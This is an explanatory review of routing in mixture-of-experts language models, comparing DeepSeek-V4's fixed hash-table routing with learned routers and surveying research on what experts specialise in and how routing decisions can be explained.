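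The number of layers with experts also matters. Switch's perplexity fell from 23.65 with 64 experts in one layer to 23.00 with 16 experts in each of five layers. The table's perplexity barely changed, from 23.16 to 23.21, even though the five-layer models had about 100 million more parameters. Each additional table can only group the same token IDs in another way, while a learned router in a later layer can use what the earlier layers have computed. Roller and colleagues' tables beat Switch most clearly in models with a single expert layer. Clark and colleagues, who put experts in half the layers, found that learned routing did better.

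Vocabulary size explains less of the difference in results. The table did worse than learned routing with a vocabulary of 267,739 tokens and better with 8,008 and 51,200, but Clark and colleagues' table did worse with only 32,000. A very large vocabulary may hurt hashing, but hashing can still do worse than a good learned router when the vocabulary is small.

The evidence favours learned routing for a model with experts in most of its layers, if the router trains well. It doesn't show that the advantage is the same in every layer, because most of these experiments used one routing method throughout the model.

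### What DeepSeek-V4 adds

*DeepSeek-V4* shows that hashing is usable in the early layers of very large models. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion, about 250 times as much text as Clark and colleagues used for each of their models. Both models worked well with hashing in their first three layers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the base version of Flash beat the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on most benchmarks. This doesn't show that hashing improved the model, because DeepSeek also changed the attention, residual connections, optimiser and training data.

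The model is also not evidence that a table works better than a learned router in those three layers. In the passage that introduces the hash layers, DeepSeek doesn't compare them with learned routing in the same positions. The previous model had ordinary feed-forward networks there, so even a measured improvement over it could come from adding experts rather than from how the new model selects them.

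A table may lose less in the first layers than in later ones. Three of the studies found that learned routers tend to use only a few experts near the start of the network. Fan and colleagues saw this in early and late layers when they left out the balancing penalty, and Cerebras reports that early and late layers sent most tokens to one or two experts even with a penalty. Mohamud and colleagues, whose routers all used few experts in the first two layers, suggest that the hidden states there may not yet differ enough to support detailed routing decisions. If so, a table in those layers would spread tokens over more experts while losing little useful context.

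Roller and colleagues' weak result for the first position does not settle the question either, because they were choosing where to put a single layer of experts. DeepSeek-V4 has experts in every layer, so its designers only had to decide how the first three layers should select them. A direct test would train the same model twice, once with hash layers in those three positions and once with learned routers.

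## What experts specialise in

An expert can specialise in the inputs it receives or in the computation it performs on them. For example, one expert might receive only the names of weekdays but process them exactly as any other expert would. Another might receive inputs that otherwise have little in common and do one precise thing to all of them, such as making a closing bracket more probable. An expert might also behave consistently in a way that nobody can put into words.

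Fixed routing determines only which tokens an expert receives. Anyone with DeepSeek's tables can list every token ID that reaches expert 17 in the first layer, but the list doesn't show what the expert does with those tokens. With learned routing, even the inputs are hard to characterise. Researchers have variously concluded that routers sort tokens by identity, by context, by task, or in no way a person would recognise.

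### Token identity

In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a family of open models and recorded which of 32 experts processed each token. Tokens from different sources spread almost evenly over the experts, so the subject of the text had little effect on routing. Language had more effect, with simplified and traditional Chinese tokens both tending to go to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean tokens to expert 14.

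Different languages mostly use different tokens, so Xue and colleagues looked at individual tokens. The token "ed" ends both "preferred" and "led", and "an" occurs in both "an apple" and "another". Each token went mainly to a few fixed experts, whatever the surrounding text. They called this context-independent specialisation.

The experts also grouped similar tokens. "Have", "has" and "had" were among the most common tokens for expert 30, and "can", "will" and "would" for expert 31. Expert 21 appeared to specialise in code and mathematics, but its most common tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. An expert can therefore appear to specialise in a subject because it processes tokens that are common in that subject.

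These preferences formed early and barely changed during training, even after Xue and colleagues cut the share of code in the data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. They suggest that sending a token to an unfamiliar expert raises the loss, which pushes the router to send it back to its usual one. A router that settles in this way is close to a lookup table whose entries were learned in training.

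An early DeepSeek model showed this pattern, but Mistral's Mixtral did not. Xue and colleagues think Mixtral differed because its experts probably started as copies of one ordinary feed-forward network.

Most of their plots also come from a single layer, the third with experts, because they saw no significant differences between layers. A later paper, *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026), did find differences. It measured how much the experts chosen for different tokens overlapped when a model continued the same code in several ways. The overlap was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223 in layer 14, compared with about 0.016 for random selections. Since the tokens differed, the extra overlap in the middle of the network probably came from the context they shared.

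### Context

Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, tested the Switch Transformer, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They used pairs of words whose similarity in meaning people had rated, with a passage of text for each word. They measured how similar the routers' scores were for the two words in each pair, then correlated this similarity with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two measures ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that they were unrelated.

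If routers used only the token's identity, adding the surrounding text should make no difference:

| Experts | Encoder, word alone | Encoder, in context | Decoder, word alone | Decoder, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

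Context raised the correlation in the encoder at every size. In the decoder, it clearly helped only with 64 or 128 experts, and with 32 it halved the correlation. Switch learned to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, and Arnold and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to models that predict the next word. The weaker decoder result may therefore not apply to models such as DeepSeek-V4, even though they consist only of a decoder.

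In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested six large mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-R1, which uses eight of 256 routed experts per token. In one experiment, the same word appeared in two sentences with either the same meaning or different ones. For example, "carry" has different meanings when people carry camping gear and when sound carries over water. In the other experiment, they changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence the same. For example, they replaced "glorious" in a sentence about a show with either "splendid", which preserves the meaning, or "notable", which doesn't.

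They compared selections with a score that corrects for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Here $o$ is the number of experts that two selections share, $k$ is the number in each selection, and $N$ is the number available. Two random selections in DeepSeek-R1 would share $8^2/256 = 0.25$ experts on average. Sharing five gives a score of 0.61, and sharing all eight gives 1.

In both experiments and all six models, the overlap was higher when the meaning matched, by more than chance could plausibly explain. The difference was largest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size. Because the difference averaged only a few hundredths across all layers, these results show that context adjusts which experts are selected, but not that it replaces token identity as an influence.

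The set-up may also overstate the effect in ordinary text. Olson and colleagues recorded the routing in prompts that asked each model to define the word, and these prompts probably bring out the word's meaning in the hidden state more strongly than ordinary text does.

### Linguistic and semantic tasks

*The Expert Strikes Back* describes experts by what they do instead of by the tokens or subjects they receive. Its method finds the passages where each expert changes the residual stream most and has a language model write a one-sentence label for the expert. The size of the change is $g_i \lVert E_i(h) \rVert$, the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector. Selection alone would be a poor guide to an expert's effect, because a selected expert can add a vector close to zero.

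The labels given to experts range from word endings to specialist knowledge. In OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, one early expert completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another continues patents and legal documents, and one in the last layer closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the administrative geography of Iran. The LaTeX expert works in one domain, but "closes brackets" describes it better than "LaTeX" because it doesn't handle LaTeX documents in general.

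The study tested whether such labels describe what the experts compute, using 30 OLMoE experts and 20 new sentences for each. Every sentence contained a trigger, where the expert should become active, and a target word that the expert should make more probable. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. On most of these sentences, the expert was among the eight experts in its layer that contributed most to the target. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it about 80% of the time.

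OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, however, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Ranking first is stronger evidence that the expert helped produce the word. The measure also estimates each expert's contribution from its output vector, without testing whether removing the expert changes the prediction.

A broader test separated the tokens an expert receives from the tokens it promotes. It sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert differed from its layer's average. In late layers, experts differed sharply in what they promoted, and the scores were highest with 5,000 groups. The researchers take this as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But finer groups tend to give higher scores anyway, because merging groups can only hide differences, so the sharp rise in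 scores towards the end of the network is more informative than which group size scored highest.

### Polysemantic neurons inside experts

The same study also tested whether the neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary feed-forward networks. It used probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a property of the text from a model's activations. Each probe could use only $k$ neurons, with $k$ between 1 and 64. If one neuron is enough to detect that a token is a verb, for example, the model has a neuron largely devoted to verbs, but if the probe needs dozens, the property is spread across many neurons.

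The tests covered 12 models and 58 properties, including parts of speech, LaTeX, program code and types of text. Probes on experts were often nearly as accurate with one neuron as with 64, while single-neuron probes on ordinary networks did noticeably worse. Experts in OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, also did better than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model of about the same total size. Neurons were cleaner in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, did better than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

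Two features of the method favour the experts. It reports the best result over all experts in all layers, and a model with 64 experts per layer gives many more chances to find one good neuron. It also tests each expert only on the tokens the router sent there, so the router has already partly sorted them. The study describes the router as a first filter and presents its figures as an upper limit on how cleanly each model represents a property.

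Even if each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert had a single meaning, the expert could still serve a thousand unrelated purposes. To treat whole experts as meaningful units, the study therefore needs a second premise, that the router sends each expert related inputs.

### Hidden-state geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from how the router computes its scores. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar raw scores:

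$$\lVert W_r h - W_r h' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

Here $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues prove a tighter version that focuses on the directions in which real hidden states vary most, and they confirm the pattern in five models. On this account, apparent specialisation is a property of the hidden states that the router only passes on.

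They describe similarity between hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain why two tokens use similar experts. Their results support only the claim that it is sufficient. In their plots, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores, which is expected because many changes to a hidden state leave every raw score the same. Even similar scores don't guarantee the same selection, because two experts may be nearly tied for the last available slot.

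The geometric account explains how each of the other accounts can be right at some depth. Near the input, hidden states mostly reflect the token, so routing does too. Wang and colleagues found that in the first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, "apple" used largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but that the overlap was smaller in later layers. They attribute the contrary finding of Xue and colleagues to insufficient training.

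Some researchers are pessimistic about naming what experts do. In one test, they collected solutions written by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts each solution activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest group of experts that handled 80% of the work. Solutions by different models to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions by the same model to different problems did. The model that wrote a solution affected the routing about as much as the problem did.

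In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. This barely affected how well the model predicted the text of prompts, but it made its predictions much worse on text that a model had written in response. Someone who studied only prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that the removed experts are idle. The effect may be specific to certain models, since it did not appear in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

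Load balancing can also change what the router responds to. Wang and colleagues show that a balancing penalty pushes the router to ignore any direction that all hidden states share, because such a direction would send every token to the same experts. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in models balanced by a bias, the method DeepSeek mainly uses. The models differ in other ways, including their training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

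### Superposed specialisation

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert specialises in several unrelated things. They call this the superposed specialisation hypothesis, by analogy with superposition in neurons. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so every expert has to cover many. Under the alternative hypothesis, domain specialisation, an expert's categories are related, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures are. Lasy and colleagues found an expert active on both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, the kind of combination that superposed specialisation predicts.

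They give two reasons to expect this. One is interference. If an expert handles two features that often occur together, the computations for one can disturb those for the other. C++ directives and spices rarely occur together, so an expert can process both with little interference.

They also argue that load balancing separates related text. When a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, a penalty for uneven load still pushes the router to spread the batch's tokens over all the experts. Medical tokens, for example, then go to many experts, and each of those experts also has to take other subjects from other batches.

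The load-balancing argument depends on how much text each penalty calculation covers. OLMoE was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which can contain thousands of documents on different subjects. But training programs often compute the penalty on small parts of a batch, and Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Qiu and colleagues that this can remove differences between experts. The argument should apply only weakly to DeepSeek-V4, which counts load over whole batches to set its biases and uses only a very small penalty within each sequence.

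Lasy and colleagues tested the hypothesis with features from sparse autoencoders. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering program grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

A single coherent domain would give one cluster. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. If the features were assigned at random among 50 clusters of equal size, the expected number would be

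$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

so the experts were far from coherent but more coherent than chance. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts retain some common theme while covering many separate subjects.

Predicting that an expert's features will fall in exactly one cluster sets a strict standard. With 50 clusters, an expert devoted to medicine could easily have features in several, and Lasy and colleagues describe medicine as a domain made up of smaller ones. The figure for chance is also approximate, because real clusters differ in size, and a random set of features would reach fewer of them than if they were all the same size.

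The result is also some evidence against a strong reading of the interference argument. If routers actively kept related features apart, an expert's features should fall into at least as many clusters as random features, but they fell into fewer. Experts appear to group related features to some extent, although interference may still limit this grouping.

Some of the conflict with *The Expert Strikes Back* comes from looking at different inputs. That study labels an expert from the passages where its output is largest, while Lasy and colleagues try to cover the full range of tokens that the router sends there. An expert could close brackets where its output is largest and do many other things elsewhere. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about reports of language-specific experts. Spanish may be only a small part of an expert's work, even if the expert often runs on Spanish text.

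### Specialised neurons in shared experts

Whole experts may be too coarse a unit for settling the question. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked individual neurons by how much they contribute on a given kind of text:

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(t)\, a(t)\big)^2}$$

For token $t$, $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $g(t)$ is its expert's gate weight, which is zero if the expert doesn't run. The neuron adds the vector $w$ to the expert's output for each unit of activation.

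Researchers took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each of five kinds of text (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code). The sets from two separate samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58% to 74%, depending on the model. Sets from different kinds overlapped by 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets. The pattern held in all six models tested, none of which was DeepSeek-V4.

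These neurons are concentrated in certain experts. If medicine accounts for a tenth of all the neurons in a layer that matter to only one kind of text, but for a quarter of those in expert 5, then expert 5 is enriched for medicine. On average, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched for a given kind of text, and they held 66% to 83% of the neurons that mattered only to that kind. The routers also sent the enriched experts, as a group, a larger share of the tokens from their own kind of text than of the tokens from other kinds, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

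An expert that gets more medical text also serves other subjects, but with other neurons. This explains how some researchers could find experts that prefer certain subjects while others found no clear boundaries between subjects. Tokens that occur in every kind of text cause some of the overlap in neurons between subjects. But when Zhou and colleagues looked only at those tokens, most of the difference between same-subject and cross-subject overlap remained, so the neurons responded to more than the token's identity.

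The score partly measures routing, since a neuron contributes nothing when its expert doesn't run. The median correlation between enrichment and routing preference ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across the six models. After Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.38. The format of the text also matters, since multiple-choice questions and free text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons. Some of what looks like specialisation in a subject is therefore specialisation in a style of document.

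The reconciliation covers only these broad subjects. It does not test whether an expert performs a task as specific as closing a bracket, or whether the fine-grained features that lead to its selection are related. The dispute between *The Expert Strikes Back* and Lasy and colleagues is therefore still open.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked how OLMoE's neuron rankings changed during pre-training. The rankings in the first and last saved versions had a correlation of only 0.34. The researchers identified 240 cases in which the rankings changed noticeably from one saved version to the next, even though no more than 5% of the routing load moved between experts. In 209 of these cases, the same thing happened on a separate set of texts. An expert's computation can therefore keep changing after its inputs have settled.

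### Experts in a hash layer

In a hash layer, a fixed table assigns tokens to experts, so the tokens each expert receives are set before training starts. The expert's neurons can still reorganise throughout training, so the table shows exactly which tokens an expert receives but not what it computes from them.

If the table is random, each expert is assigned an arbitrary mixture of tokens. An expert in DeepSeek-V4-Flash might have "bank", a Chinese character, a piece of Python and the end of a chemical name among its roughly 3,030 token IDs. This mixture would not be evidence of how the model organises language, whereas a similar mixture in a learned layer would be evidence about what training produced. DeepSeek's actual tables may be less arbitrary.

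One token can make up most of an expert's input even when the routing table assigns the expert thousands of token IDs. Suppose one of those IDs makes up 4% of the text, and the other 3,029 together make up 2.3%. The common token then accounts for nearly two-thirds of the tokens the expert processes. Someone who labelled the expert from a sample of its inputs might describe it as a specialist in that token, even though the table also assigns it the others.

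In the 2021 experiments, models that grouped similar tokens had experts with more readable inputs but predicted text worse than models that used a random table. This fits the interference argument, because a random table mostly groups unrelated tokens without a router having to learn to. The load-balancing argument doesn't apply, since each token's place in the table is fixed.

The geometric account also does not explain how these layers select experts. They route by token ID, so two tokens with almost identical hidden states can go to entirely different experts if their IDs differ, and "bank" goes to the same six experts in every sentence. In the same-word test of Olson and colleagues, a DeepSeek hash layer would score exactly 1 for matching token IDs, whether or not the meanings matched.

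A random table probably loses little context this early in the network, but it loses the grouping of similar tokens. The router that Xue and colleagues studied sent "can", "will" and "would" to the same expert, whereas a random table would usually separate them. The grouping lets a reader name the kind of word an expert handles.

None of the studies discussed here measures polysemanticity in DeepSeek-V4's hash layers, and their findings support conflicting predictions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses only 6 of 256 routed experts per token, a smaller fraction than any model in *The Expert Strikes Back*. If using few experts makes neurons less polysemantic, the neurons in its hash layers should be unusually easy to interpret. If the cause is instead that a learned router sends related tokens to the same expert, a random table should remove much of the benefit. Even if the neurons were easy to interpret,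 labelling whole experts would be hard to justify, because the tokens sent to each expert would not form a related group.

Comparing the three hash layers with the 40 learned ones would not separate these explanations, since layers near the input differ from later ones in many other ways. A clearer test would apply the same probes to two models that differ only in how their early layers route tokens. But a hash expert receives only the tokens in its rows, so a probe for LaTeX commands would have no positive examples in an expert whose rows contain none.

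## How a routing decision can be explained

In a hash layer, the table fully explains every selection. If "bank" goes to expert 17, that is because its row lists expert 17. The row is also enough to answer any what-if question about the selection, since nothing else affects it.

The row that assigns "bank" to expert 17 can be explained only by how the designers filled the table. If they filled it at random, nothing about "bank" makes it suitable for expert 17. If they filled it to balance the load across experts, the assignment depends on how often "bank" and other tokens occur, not on what they mean.

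Explaining a router's choice takes more than predicting it. An explanation identifies the property of the text that led to the choice, such as the token being a verb or occurring in a legal document. When a random table assigns tokens to experts, anyone with the table can predict every choice perfectly, but there is no property to identify beyond the token's identity.

A learned router's selection can also be predicted exactly, by multiplying the hidden state by the scoring matrix and ranking the results. But the hidden state is thousands of unlabelled numbers, so the calculation doesn't show which property of the text mattered. A learned router still gives researchers more to look for than a random table does, because training shaped its scores.

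### RouterInterp's three steps

Lasy and colleagues designed RouterInterp to explain routing decisions in words. The method starts from features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the hidden state. Features suit the task because a router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, so a property of the text can affect the routing scores only if the hidden state represents it in a form that this multiplication can detect.

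The first step is to find the features whose removal would change whether the router selects a given expert. The method measures how safely expert $i$ is selected by its margin,

$$m_i = z_i - \tau_i$$

where $z_i$ is the expert's raw score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. A positive margin means that the expert runs. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token and gives its four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Expert 2 has a margin of 1, because it needs to beat expert 3's score of 0. If a feature contributes 1.3 to that margin, removing the feature lowers it to −0.3, and expert 3 runs instead.

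The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features. Instead of removing them one at a time, the method estimates each contribution from the gradient:

$$c_{if} = a_f \, d_f \cdot \nabla_h m_i$$

Here $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, and $d_f$ is its direction in the hidden state. The method favours features that contribute more when the expert runs than when it doesn't. It assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the top 45 features for each expert.

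In the second step, the method collects two sets of passages for each feature. The feature is active in both sets, but the router selects the expert in only one. Both sets are needed because a feature may be active on many tokens that the router sends to other experts. If a feature responds to opening brackets, for example, comparing the sets might show that the expert runs only on brackets that follow a function name.

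In the third step, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 in these experiments) receives the passages, grouped by feature, and writes a single description of when the expert runs. For one randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description lists bruises and other injuries, the notation of code, mathematics and law, the last syllables of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Lasy and colleagues expect a list like this if experts specialise in several unrelated things.

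### What the scores measure

To test a description, Lasy and colleagues gave it to another language model along with 100 new passages. In 15 of them, the router had sent at least one token to the expert, and they highlighted those tokens. In the other 85, the expert had not run, and they highlighted random tokens. The model had to judge from the description which passages had tokens routed to the expert.

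The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that get a "yes"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect score is 1, and answering "yes" every time gives 0.26. These are the averages over the layers tested:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
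| List of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description based on the expert's largest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The middle row uses the labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back*. That study reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of its test passages were positive, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. Its test also accepted looser matches.

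Having a language model write the description accounts for only part of RouterInterp's lead. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions of an expert's most common token pairs and descriptions based on whole passages without features both scored 0.42. The token-pair descriptions were too narrow and missed many cases. The whole-passage descriptions caught 81% of the true cases, but they were so broad that 70% of their positive predictions were wrong.

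Even RouterInterp's descriptions are only approximate. With one of the two autoencoder settings, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64, which means about 10 correct detections and 11 false alarms in a test of 100 passages.

The negative passages are also unusual. The router in gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts for each token, so a given expert runs on about one token in eight. If selections were independent, only about 2% of 30-token passages would have no tokens routed to that expert. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a description separates neighbouring tokens in ordinary text, a task closer to what the router does.

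Using a language model as the judge seems less of a problem. In a check on 150 examples, its answers matched people's 86% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### From features to words

Lasy and colleagues also predicted selections directly from the features, without any description. They trained a simple classifier for each expert that uses the features active on a token to predict whether the expert will run. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions based on which experts each token is usually routed to.

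The classifier's 0.73 comes from single tokens in one layer, while the descriptions' 0.49 comes from whole passages and averages five layers, so the difference can't be read as just the information lost in translating features into words. In layer 16, the descriptions score higher than the classifier, 0.52 to 0.44.

A prose explanation will probably still lose some information, because the classifier can give each feature a precise weight and add up many weak signals, which prose cannot easily do. When Lasy and colleagues limited the classifier to eight active features per token instead of 128, its score in layer 12 fell from 0.73 to 0.27. A selection that depends on dozens of small contributions may have no short explanation, even if every contribution has a clear meaning.

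The features are also incomplete. In layer 16, where the classifier did worst, the autoencoder failed to reproduce 19% of the variation in the hidden state. The autoencoders also take the residual stream as input before the layer's attention step, while the router takes it afterwards, so the features don't directly include what attention has just added from earlier words.

Token identity predicted routing better near the input. Predictions from the token alone scored 0.47 in layer 4 and 0.30 in layer 12. In a hash layer, predictions using the whole token-to-expert table would score 1.

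RouterInterp's first step has no equivalent in a hash layer, because a hash layer doesn't use scores to choose experts. Someone could skip that step and give a language model passages that reached a particular hash expert. The model might write a plausible description of the most common tokens assigned to that expert, and the description could score well at predicting selections on new passages because the same tokens would keep appearing. But if the table assigned tokens to experts at random, any theme in the description would be a coincidence. A high score therefore doesn't show that the description explains why the expert was selected.

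Even for a learned router, the features explain only what raised an expert's score, not why training paired those features with that expert. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether tokens are routed to the same expert because they have similar content or because they need similar processing. Distinguishing the two would require studying what the expert does as well as which tokens it receives.

### Tracing a score to earlier layers

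A router's score can also be traced to the parts of the model that produced it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use the fact that the hidden state is a running sum, and multiplying a sum by a vector is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results. For layer $l$, this gives

$$z_i = \frac{1}{r}\left( w_i \cdot h^0 + \sum_{c=1}^{l} w_i \cdot a^c + \sum_{c=1}^{l-1} w_i \cdot y^c \right)$$

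where $h^0$ is the embedding, $a^c$ is the output of attention in layer $c$, and $y^c$ is the output of that layer's experts. The number $r$ rescales the hidden state to a standard size before the router reads it. (The formula treats the trained constants in this rescaling as part of $w_i$.) Each attention output splits further into the outputs of separate attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention step. Each $y^c$ splits into the weighted outputs of the experts that ran.

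Here is how the split might look for the scores in the earlier example:

| Source | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Earlier experts | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The layer selects experts 1 and 2. Without attention's contribution, the scores would be 1.8, 0, 0.3 and −0.1, so expert 3 would replace expert 2. The embedding does not affect the selection here because it adds the same amount to every score. Li and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across experts. In this example, the variance is 0 for the embedding, about 0.49 for attention and about 0.59 for the earlier experts.

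The contributions add up exactly to the scores, but they only approximate the effect of removing a component, because removing it would also change $r$ and the outputs of any layers in between.

### Which parts of the model influence routing

Li and colleagues applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using up to 5,000 short samples of web text. The embedding's influence was strong in the first two expert layers of OLMoE but faded quickly in later ones. Its contributions also depended on the token's part of speech, with function words such as "the" and "of" forming the clearest groups.

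In OLMoE's first four layers, attention influenced routing more than earlier experts did. In later layers, earlier experts usually had more influence. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because experts add larger and more distinctive vectors to the residual stream, while attention mostly mixes information that is already there.

A few experts had an outsized influence on routing much later in the network. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 (counting from zero) had its greatest influence around layer 6, with a second peak near layer 10. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 had the most influence of any expert on all the later layers.

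To check that these numbers reflect real effects, Li and colleagues deleted the contributions of each of the 64 experts in OLMoE's layer 1, one expert at a time, and measured how many places the selected experts in later layers moved in the ranking. Deleting expert 9's contributions had by far the largest effect. Across the 64 experts, the correlation between variance and movement was 0.60 for layer 5, 0.71 for layer 10 and 0.58 for layer 15, so variance is a useful but imperfect guide to an expert's effect on later routing.

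A further test suggested that the influence passes through another expert. When Li and colleagues replaced expert 9's output with zeros, the unusual influence of both layer 1 and layer 4 disappeared. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14 in layer 4, and that the two together affect routing from layer 5 onwards.

Attention heads with a known function also influenced routing. Li and colleagues tested OLMoE on sentences in which John gives a drink to someone and the model has to supply the name Mary, which appeared earlier. The heads that help find the right name usually had more influence on the router than heads with no clear role in the task. Tracing a routing decision to these heads comes closer to giving a reason for it, because researchers can describe what the heads do. Tracing a score to expert 9 in layer 1 explains less until someone works out what expert 9 responds to.

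### The same split in a hash layer

Splitting a selection score into parts cannot explain a selection in a hash layer, because the layer has no selection scores. A researcher could trace the scores from the trained gate in DeepSeek's hash layers, but those scores don't determine which experts run.

The split does help to explain how much weight the selected experts get. Suppose again that the row for "bank" lists only experts 17 and 203, whose raw scores are 2 and 0 in the sentence about the river. In the first layer, no earlier experts have run, so the scores have only two sources, the embedding and the first attention step:

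| Source | River: expert 17 | River: expert 203 | Money: expert 17 | Money: expert 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Raw score | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In this example, the embedding favours neither expert. Attention gives expert 17 a weight of 0.64 in the sentence about the river and 0.36 in the sentence about money. The table explains why these two experts run, and the split explains why their weights differ between the sentences. (For simplicity, the example ignores rescaling, which can differ between sentences. In DeepSeek-V4, the calculation would also have to follow each contribution through the mixing of the residual stream's four strands.)

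Influence should also be measured by the variance across only the six experts in the token's row, because the other 250 cannot run. A contribution that is equal for all six can still change the weights. For example, adding 2 to both scores in the river sentence changes the weights from 0.64 and 0.36 to about 0.58 and 0.42. Softmax weights would not change, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

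### Routers designed to be readable

Instead of explaining an ordinary router afterwards, researchers can design one whose scores are easier to read. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* gives each expert a trained vector called an anchor, $a_i$, and scores it by the angle between the anchor and the hidden state:

$$z_i = T \cdot \frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert a_i \rVert}$$

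The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The trained number $T$ controls how strongly the router favours the closest anchors.

An ordinary router can choose an expert just because its row is long. If $h = (1, 1)$, the rows $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ give raw scores of 3 and 2, so the router chooses the first expert even though the second row points in the same direction as $h$. The rows' cosine similarities with $h$ are 0.71 and 1, so a cosine router chooses the second expert.

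The study tested whether this produces more coherent experts by training cosine and ordinary routers in otherwise identical models. Each model had four layers of 256 experts and trained on Wikipedia text. One training schedule began with one expert per token and the other with two, and both later moved to four. To measure coherence, a separate language model rated how similar each expert's 20 leading tokens were to one another. These are averages over three runs:

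| Starting number of experts per token | Router | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary | 12.45 | 0.361 |
| One | Cosine | 12.57 | 0.362 |
| Two | Ordinary | 12.57 | 0.325 |
| Two | Cosine | 12.52 | 0.326 |

Changing the router made almost no difference to coherence, while changing the schedule shifted it by 0.036. The study concludes that specialisation comes from the training recipe, including the load-balancing penalty, rather than from the router's cosine form. But all four versions used the same penalty, so this comparison is direct evidence only about the schedule.

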